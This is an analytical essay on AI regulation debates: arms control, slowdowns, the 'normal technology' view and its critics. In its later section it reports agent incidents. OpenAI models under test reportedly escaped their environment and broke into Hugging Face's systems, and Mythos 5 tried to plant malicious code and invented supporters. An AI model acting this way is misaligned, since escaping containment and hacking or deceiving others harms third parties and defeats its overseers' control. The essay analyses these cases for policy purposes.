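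Rhodes is right about what governments have the power to do. The United States could demand safety tests for every model sold there, whatever China did. But his list doesn't show that the rules would be worthwhile if rivals ignored them. Koonin disputes that they would be, calling regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". Bakiner thinks political support is what's missing, and wants a broad alliance behind a comprehensive set of principles. He notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump reacted angrily. So at least part of the obstacle in 2026 was one president's opinion, which is easier to change than the rivalry between the United States and China.

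The history of arms control contains evidence for both sides. Lamberth and Scharre observe that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet countries have banned chemical weapons and kept their nuclear arsenals because nuclear weapons are more useful. That is a bad sign for AI, which many armed forces consider a "game-changing" technology. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. This restraint ended after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

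But countries have kept nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases out of Antarctica, and they agreed to both before anyone depended on having them there. The United States and the Soviet Union even limited missiles they valued highly. Lamberth and Scharre think it helped that only two governments had to agree and that the limits applied in peacetime. Two countries also lead frontier AI for now, although software spreads more easily than missiles. Koonin himself supports narrow agreements, such as on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear ones, because the harm would be terrible and the lost benefits small.

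People who want a wider agreement argue that restraint can be in each rival's interest. Mass unemployment or an escaped swarm of AI agents would hurt the United States and China alike, whichever country had built the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances that would leave people free to use today's beneficial applications. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* takes this kind of limited, conditional slowdown seriously but doubts that the world "still has the political capacity to stop." Amodei goes further, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, though he does want companies to slow down.

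In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic had therefore held back first, which people who rely on the rivalry argument say companies don't do.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race between companies that are often only a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the delay postponed dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate as two to three days. Both can be right, because Amodei was talking about a company's place in the race and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive.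 Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, and its competitors didn't stop.

The same group estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has said it will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay that Lifland reports |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
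| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improved model | About 2 months for fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These forecasts are uncertain, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. But if they are even roughly right, a two-week wait for every model slows progress more than a single six-week break, because each wait delays the work that would have produced the next model. The design of a rule can therefore matter more than how much developers give up. Lifland still considers all these delays too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate with China, and to resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly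 as it safely can.

Voluntary promises across the industry have been weaker than Anthropic's. At the White House on September 29, executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment they called "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. A company that keeps such a promise can't be sure its competitors are doing the same, and that uncertainty makes rivals race.

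Rivalry makes a worldwide halt unlikely for now, but it is a much weaker obstacle to slowing or steering AI. A single company can do a little of either and a single government can do rather more, though whoever acts alone gives up some of its lead.

### Regulating AI takes more AI

Roy Heidelberg (2026) argues in *Nobody's Decision* that modern states and companies had grown too complicated for human minds to manage, and that AI developed partly to complete their systems of transparency, accountability and regulation. He thinks everyone else in the dispute so far has the history backwards, because they treat AI as something that arrived from outside and that governments must now catch up with. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, was also a theorist of organisations. The name of cybernetics, an early field that studied control and communication, shares its Greek root with the word "government".

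Heidelberg concludes that "to regulate or control AI, we will need AI", and he asks "who controls the controller?" He borrows the medical term "iatrogenic", which describes an illness caused by treatment, to argue that each new layer of oversight by officials and policy experts makes society more dependent on the technology they are trying to control. He deliberately offers no policy programme because he believes the appetite for technical solutions created the problem.

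The historical part of the argument doesn't settle much, because AI could be easy or hard to control even if people developed it to control other things. Governments built the early internet and still struggle to police it. They also promoted much of aviation for their own purposes, and they have had considerable success in regulating it.

The practical part is harder to dismiss. Even under the proposal to put human inspectors in AI companies, the inspectors would use AI agents to search records for possible violations. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best defences against badly built or malicious AI. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 busy agents could keep 500 human reviewers occupied, so people who want close supervision will probably have to automate some of it.

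But depending on a technology doesn't make it impossible to govern. Tax authorities use computers to audit companies that sell computers, and police forces investigate other police forces. These arrangements work tolerably well when the checker doesn't answer to whoever it checks and a person can examine a sample of its work. An AI monitor could meet both conditions if a regulator chose it, it came from a different developer than the agents it watched, and human staff regularly tested it with planted violations. It would fail them if it ran on the same model as those agents, or if the regulator no longer had staff who could tell when it was wrong.

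People can enforce many rules without AI. In June, a company switched off two models after officials wrote a letter. Someone with a calendar and access to the company's records can enforce a waiting period. Heidelberg could fairly answer that the models came back within three weeks and people resumed depending on them. That is a reason to worry about what society is becoming, and perhaps to prefer simple limits over elaborate automated oversight, but it doesn't show that the limits can't work.

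## The case against special rules for AI, and the replies

People who make the desirability objection accept that rules for AI could work but object to the side effects. For example, the rules might keep useful products off the market or hand control of the technology to a few companies and officials.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest expert version of this view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will shape its own future. The essay is less dismissive of AI than the word "normal" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, and Narayanan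 (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's scale with that of the industrial revolution.

### Invention, adoption and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often call "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to jobs, customs and laws. Researchers can speed up invention enormously without speeding up diffusion. Electricity, for example, barely raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

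They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic built a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

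In their view, AI's benefits and harms come mainly from people using it, so if use spreads over decades, regulators have time to deal with problems industry by industry.

They also expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control. They see many methods between having a person approve every action and leaving the safety decisions to a well-trained model. An audit checks a system before release and at intervals afterward. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. The principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, gives a program access only to what its task requires, so an agent that sorts invoices could read them but not pay them.

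This plan relies little on training models to refuse harmful requests, because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market pressure will push many companies to adopt such controls. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads on safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a harm to a news feed than a crash to a car. Kolt (2024) thinks AI developers generally underinvest in safety, because they are racing one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Narayanan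 and Kapoor describe the same failure in the early mining and meatpacking industries, and say regulation ended those races by making companies pay for poor safety. Their optimism about markets therefore depends on regulators stepping in where market pressure fails.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, includes export controls, licences to build or release models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce it for long, and they would object to it even if it partly worked. If a handful of companies supplied the model behind nearly every application, one flaw would expose all those applications, just as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. A society that relied on restricting access to models would also be badly prepared if somebody stole one.

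They prefer resilience, which prepares society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and they sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press;
- building the means to make good policy, through technical experts in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems;
- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers;
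- spreading AI more widely, through competition and open-weight models, and having several regulators instead of one.

They recommend the first three groups whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Policymakers can't simply compromise between protecting against a runaway system and protecting against people who misuse AI, because the first calls for limiting development to a few closely watched developers and the second calls for spreading AI so that defenders have it too.

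Several of these measures are binding rules for AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest taxing those companies to support journalism and the arts. They call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". Citing them against all AI law is a misreading, because they object to licences and release bans, especially those based on a belief about future AI that reasonable people can reject.

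### The dispute over extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson found their economics persuasive. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he noted that growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

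Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. According to the reply, Thompson thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Their case instead depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

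They describe three features that make an intervention more extraordinary. It acts on anticipated harms that nobody has demonstrated. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the democratic process, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. By this test, the chip export controls of the time were modest. The June letter that led Anthropic to shut down two models came a few weeks later and seems to have had all three features.

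They also predict that nonproliferation would require ever wider restrictions. Open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones, so a government serious about keeping dangerous abilities scarce would soon have to restrict those models too, and then ordinary customers' access to private ones. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The critics acknowledge a precedent on the other side, since Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

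Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that defenders can cope comes from computer security. For years, anyone could download programs that find software flaws on a superhuman scale, yet these programs became core tools for defenders. The comparison is less reassuring for newer AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's "end-to-end" practice ranges, which test much more than finding a flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

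They also concede that resilience is politically difficult, because it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. An order to an AI company needs only the executive branch. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers fail to invest in resilience, they may have to respond to events with measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Six months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience "the most neglected component". By their own argument, the United States was heading for those measures.

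The two policies can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, a mild restriction on AI companies, could give defenders more time to prepare.

### Whether existing law is enough

A simpler objection is that existing law already covers the harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from April 2026, describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", under which the government would do little beyond enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards.

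Lawyers have refined this objection. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, agrees that AI is risky but argues that "AI" is too broad a thing to regulate. Stout was responding to a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, about how to reconcile the case against broad advance regulation with serious dangers in hacking and biology. In Stout's view, the danger comes from particular capabilities and who can access them, so a rule for AI systems as a whole burdens much harmless activity and may still miss the misuse. Stout would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, and perhaps identity checks, like those banks run, for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities.

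This is good advice about drafting, but it doesn't get rid of special rules. Somebody has to decide which models have the sensitive capabilities and test them. A duty to check those models' customers would be a rule for AI, though a narrower one than Stout's opponents want.

Stout also repeats Ball's best example of a gap in existing law. Legal limits on surveillance date from a time when watching people required scarce human attention. Ball says AI can supply "millions and tens of millions of analysts", so a government could buy commercially available data about everyone and have software examine it. A law that seemed adequate when this was impractical may now permit it. Congress could close the gap without mentioning AI, but it would still have to pass a new surveillance law.

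Carnegie adds that, for the most capable systems, the law may need to act before any harm occurs. Existing law often acts afterward, through prosecutions or lawsuits, and how well the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm is a separate question. Opponents of early rules answer that legislators should wait for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress who complained of "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. It also quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked for a science-based approach. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but developers hold much of it. Requiring them to report dangerous incidents would help to supply it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour such rules.

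None of these arguments count against laws on harms that AI already causes. A Jotwell review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes this point about it and lists deepfakes, misinformation and environmental damage among the problems legislators can address now.

### Benefits that rules might cost

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which became a standard text for people who wanted as few rules as possible. It promised every child a patient AI tutor and said it was a category error to fear that AI might decide to kill people. Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could and governments to use it to strengthen society's defences.

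The case has since changed. Stout doesn't deny the danger but argues, as Andreessen did, that the capabilities that create the risk are also needed to manage it. If licensed inspectors slow the spread of defensive AI, they may leave small organisations exposed to attackers who ignore the rules.

Kapoor and colleagues give more everyday examples of lost benefits. They write that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some places ban AI legal advice. They want society to ask whether drug testing could be faster, so that patients benefit sooner from drugs AI helps discover. Such losses are easy to overlook because patients who die waiting for a drug may never learn that a rule delayed it, whereas patients harmed by a bad AI diagnosis can complain to a regulator.

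The argument is sound for particular rules, but regulation can also speed up the use of a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online contracts. They also cite 2016 aviation rules that gave owners of small drones clear requirements and led many more to register. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't know who will be blamed for an AI error may not buy AI tools until a rule settles who is responsible.

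### Who gains power from rules, and who gains without them

Andreessen also accused some AI executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Stout sees a similar danger in licensed private inspectors, a design close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The companies would pay the inspectors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an inspector might go easy on a company to keep it as a client.

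How serious this is depends on the rule. A licence that costs $5 million would ruin a start-up but barely affect a giant, whereas a reporting duty that applies only to the largest developers mostly burdens companies that can afford it. A company powerful enough to capture a regulator is probably also powerful enough to stop one from being created, so the absence of rules doesn't prove that no company has captured the process.

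The worry about government power is stronger. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, warned in June 2026 that the Trump administration's plan to classify its AI tests and put intelligence agencies in charge could lead to the government controlling access to the best models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to* (2026) reports his fear of "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective" and his insistence that he would say the same under any president. OpenAI would benefit from looser control, but the concern doesn't depend on his employer, because a government that alone had the best models could use them to watch people who had nothing comparable.

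Yet officials had acquired much of this power without an AI statute. That spring, the White House intervened over the release of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for when to do so, and quotes Ball's description of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer blames the improvisation on the absence of regulation, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect later risks to be harder to handle this way. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit officials as well as companies. So someone who fears an overbearing government has a reason to want such a law.

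Ball himself has moved in this direction. According to SmarterX, he proposed in a June 2026 essay that the government regulate AI laboratories instead of individual models, and certify independent auditors to check each laboratory against its own published safety plan. Stout's worry about inspectors also applies to these auditors.

If legislators do nothing, companies make many of the decisions in their place. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick quotes Langdon Winner's remark that technological innovations are "similar to legislative acts", because they set terms that people may live under for generations. For example, Anthropic gave major companies early access to Mythos, so they had time to look for weaknesses in their own systems while everyone else had to wait. Anthropic may have chosen well, but voters had no say in who got access first.

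Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern is locking society into a poor arrangement. That is a good reason to avoid elaborate rules too early, but delay can also lock in a poor arrangement, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation for now while building the expertise and institutions that the government will need if AI becomes as important as the industrial revolution.

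### Critics who think AI is not normal

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), Olivia Helen accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about resilience, but for the opposite reason. She thinks defences matter more if AI is unlike anything before it. She also accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but argues that this is a fact about institutions and that a slow transformation can still be greater than any earlier one.

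Her best argument is against the claim that AI will not be more capable than people who work with AI. After losing at chess to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. Helen writes that the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this example and reply that chess rewards speed, which few real tasks do. But Helen points out that when people predicted the shapes of proteins, accuracy was a bigger problem than speed. Their predictions had stalled at around 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

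In mid-2025, the AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that how fast AI spreads depends more on the boldest users than on cautious hospitals, and that the most important of these users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day the model is finished. If AI then helps build better AI faster, slow adoption elsewhere won't hold the technology back. The group accepts that audits and restricted access are useful for systems near human ability, but doubts that they would contain a much more capable adversary, just as a good password won't stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

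The two sides also disagree about how to handle risks nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this view with early March 2020, when some people thought worries about the spread of COVID-19 rested on too many unproven assumptions. It argues that uncertainty about whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. This is right, but it doesn't show which precautions are worth taking, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several that would help if the risk is real.

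The two sides therefore disagree less about practical measures than about theory. In November 2025, both men published a joint statement with the AI Futures Project's forecasters in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all wanted developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, and governments to build up expertise. They also agreed that no current AI should control critical systems on its own.

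### How the predictions are faring

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions so that people could tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and the joint statement added some that both sides shared. There is now evidence on several of these predictions. Some of the evidence more favorable to their view comes from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

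| Prediction | Evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes the economy gradually, over decades | Average growth and unemployment under 5% in May 2026 (Thompson) | Holding, though national totals can hide losses in particular jobs |
| People adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work | A 2024 study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions (AI Futures Project) | Wrong for advice, less clear for decisions AI makes alone |
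| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events | AI about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027 (*AI is Not Normal Technology*) | Holding, perhaps not for long |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates (*AI is Not Normal Technology*) | Not yet tested |
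| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 (shared by both sides) | An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry (*AI is Not Normal Technology*) | Failed, at least in mathematics |

Helen says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing. The trend in forecasting supports her, but that prediction fails only if AI outperforms trained people, and it had not yet matched them. The persuasion study doesn't test the other prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. She also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which come closer to testing it, but they don't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

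Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about business incentives has held up less well. They wrote that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense, and that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. In July 2025, an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it offline briefly and then restored it, and according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Neither company left the market, so the commercial penalty for poor control seems weaker than they assumed.

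The most important prediction concerns AI that improves itself. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. A few months later, Kapoor and colleagues reported a direct test in which frontier agents wrote AI research papers. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI improves very fast, and open-ended tasks, where it does not. Mathematics is largely the first kind, so AI's progress there fits their account. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If later papers pass, the condition Narayanan named will be much closer, and governments will have reason to reconsider the fourth group of resilience measures, starting with the release of powerful open-weight models.

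## Whether present AI systems act without human direction

The tool view and the agent view disagree on the factual question of whether some AI systems already take important steps that nobody directed. Rules for the people who direct AI systems may be enough if those people direct everything important the systems do, but otherwise the rules leave gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Most of the argument since then has been about this event.

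Almost nobody disputes that sentence, but people draw very different conclusions from it, often because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether the models have intentions as a person does, while others ask whether the models take consequential steps that no person chose.

### Why unchosen steps matter more than intentions

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its data-storage bill, and the agent deletes an archive that the law requires the company to keep. Nobody asked for the deletion or expected it. The company will want to know whether anyone could have stopped it, whether a backup exists and what else the agent deleted. It can answer these questions without deciding whether the agent meant any harm, and a rule that a person must approve every deletion would have saved the archive either way. Even a system with real intentions would be much easier to regulate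 than this agent if it could not act without a person's approval.

Most proposed rules for AI agents resemble the rule about deletions. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) recommends incident reports, outside audits and security standards in response to the July break-in, and points out that people can support these measures without believing that models are about to go rogue.

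Intentions do matter for some purposes. Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, and anyone who thought software could suffer might want laws to protect it. People who investigate failures also find it hard to avoid words for mental states. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asking whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether there had been "value drift" between it and its subagents. An engineer could ask much the same question without the word "knew" by asking what text the programs had passed to one another.

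### The quarrel over the July break-in

Newport thinks the break-in revealed nothing fundamentally new, because a prompt loop that runs unchecked for long enough will eventually carry out a bad plan. Programmers who use similar software at work correct it constantly, but the test deliberately excluded people to find out what the software could do alone. Newport calls the idea that the model developed malicious intent nonsensical, and he blames OpenAI. He cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were "unsurprised" by the real one.

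If the report is right, OpenAI was careless, but that doesn't mean anyone chose the break-in. A haulage firm that sends out exhausted drivers can expect a crash without anyone there knowing or choosing which car the lorry will hit.

OpenAI also published some of the text that its models generated before acting. One passage described what was happening as hacking and added, "We should not." Many readers took this as evidence of a guilty mind. Newport gives two reasons for doubt. Studies have found that such text can be unrelated to how a model reached its answer, and models trained on science fiction are more likely to produce stories of AI running amok when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. These are good reasons not to treat the text as a confession, but it could still be useful as a warning if such passages tend to appear shortly before trouble.

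The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story in a widely read account, in which the agents founded "civilizations", became giddy with excitement and desperately wanted things. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the core of Seth's reply and endorses it. Seth writes that AI agents feel nothing, want nothing and cannot die. He worries that words like "wanted" distract people from OpenAI's lax containment, mislead them about why the software behaved as it did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

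Patel offered no evidence that the agents felt anything, so Seth was right to object to the giddiness. But Seth goes too far when he also denies that agents can "figure things out" and compares the way they follow their code to water running downhill. Programmers wrote the loop, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside the model that determine which step it suggests. Engineers can usually predict where water will run, whereas Seth himself writes that these agents did "unexpectedly bad things". He and Marcus are right that the word "wanted" can hide an engineer's mistake, but saying "It did what its code told it to do" can also hide the fact that the engineers didn't know what the code would do.

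The technology journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answers three common dismissals in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He finds it most ridiculous to claim that the break-in was a marketing stunt, and replies that OpenAI failed to notice it for several days and that law enforcement got involved. Scott Alexander adds, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training afterwards, which would be an expensive way to advertise. Alexander says he will withdraw this point if the company had to stop its computers anyway. Klonick doesn't believe the stunt theory either, but thinks OpenAI described its own failure in a way that also advertised its models. That is a reason to discount how the company described the break-in, but not to doubt that it happened.

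Another dismissal was that agents have no agency, so the only intent was that of the person who wrote the prompt. Newton replies that AI companies can be responsible for their models even though the models are "not fully under the control of their makers." He is right that a lack of agency wouldn't make the software harmless. OpenAI lacked control in the sense that it did not know what its models would do next, but it could switch them off, and eventually it did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, see no evidence that the agents were beyond human control. They count roughly nine weeks between when OpenAI first noticed something wrong and when it ended the experiments.

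The last dismissal was that the models had merely reproduced the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Newton accepts that training data probably influences what models do, but says people should worry more if models can act out the fiction they were trained on. He adds that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care where the idea came from. But the source should matter to the company that trained the model, because it can change the training data.

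Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, prefers to discuss what AI software now does rather than what it is. In *Agency and Agents*, Mollick (2026) defines agency as "the initiative to act". He writes that until recently a person generally had to decide what work to give an AI system, even one that could work for hours, but that this is no longer always so. In one case he describes, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security challenge and access to the internet. The agent tried to get malicious code into unrelated software and generated messages from made-up people supporting the change.

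Mollick's second case is hard to blame on sloppy containment, because the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access. But "initiative" describes the software's methods better than its goals. In both cases the software came up with a way of doing the task that nobody had suggested, but a person had set that task, and the software did not take up a project of its own.

By October, more sceptical accounts had appeared. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, accuses journalists and researchers of repeating "AI company ad copy", and says the agents were badly restricted and not acting independently. OpenAI had told a conference that its agents were bounded by the access they could get. From this, Higgins reasons that either the restrictions allowed the agents to reach Hugging Face or someone had designed the restrictions badly. Higgins also points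 out that the outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relied on a limited timeline from OpenAI, and that METR's report did not address how effective the safeguards were.

METR's report has a serious gap, because readers can't tell from it how hard it was for the models to get out. But Higgins's either-or argument is about the barrier. A weak barrier explains how the software was able to reach Hugging Face but not why it went there, and Higgins doesn't identify anyone who told it to.

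### How much each side concedes

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether the models took steps that no person chose. Even Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes an academic, Oli Buckley, who concedes that they did while warning against the phrase "rogue AI".

| Writer | Do the models have intentions? | Did they take steps that no person chose? |
|---|---|---|
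| Newport | No | Yes; the test left the software to plan and act entirely on its own |
| Seth, reprinted by Marcus | No; they have no wants or experiences | In effect yes; they did bad things that nobody expected |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No independent intent, knowledge or agency | Yes, in long runs without manual approval, though people set the goals and limits |
| Buckley, quoted by Bode | No agenda of their own | Yes; they went further than their operators anticipated |
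| Higgins | No | Denies that they acted independently; blames poor restrictions |
| Newton, in Platformer | Not sentient as a human is; otherwise beside the point | Yes |
| Mollick | Takes no position | Yes |

People who fear AI agents also make concessions, and can accept nearly everything Newport says about OpenAI's carelessness. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers Scientific American interviewed, agreed that the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and worries about what more powerful models might do, told the magazine that a company that builds an AI has to be able to contain it.

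The remaining disagreement depends partly on what counts as direction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that its models found ways onto the internet without human direction, in pursuit of a "rather narrow testing goal". Nobody directed them, then, in the ordinary sense. Astral Codex Ten notes that the test had even asked for solutions that used only "the intended method". But people had trained the models, and training rewards them for getting answers right, whatever the method, so in that sense the models did what people had shaped them to do.

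Training makes some kinds of AI behaviour more likely without specifying any particular act, much as paying sales staff only by commission gives them a reason to lie to customers. The company deserves some of the blame when one of them lies, but it didn't choose the lie and won't know about it until someone checks. A regulator who wants to prevent particular acts by AI systems therefore needs measures that apply while the software runs.

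Some present AI systems take consequential steps that no person chose while working on tasks that people set. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual protections for its test. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, suspects that some of the models had never gone through alignment training, the stage meant to make a model behave as its developer wants. Alexander says this is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat the break-in as typical of the AI agents that people buy.

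### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, which rates AI agents by how long their tasks would take a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

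P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance of success.

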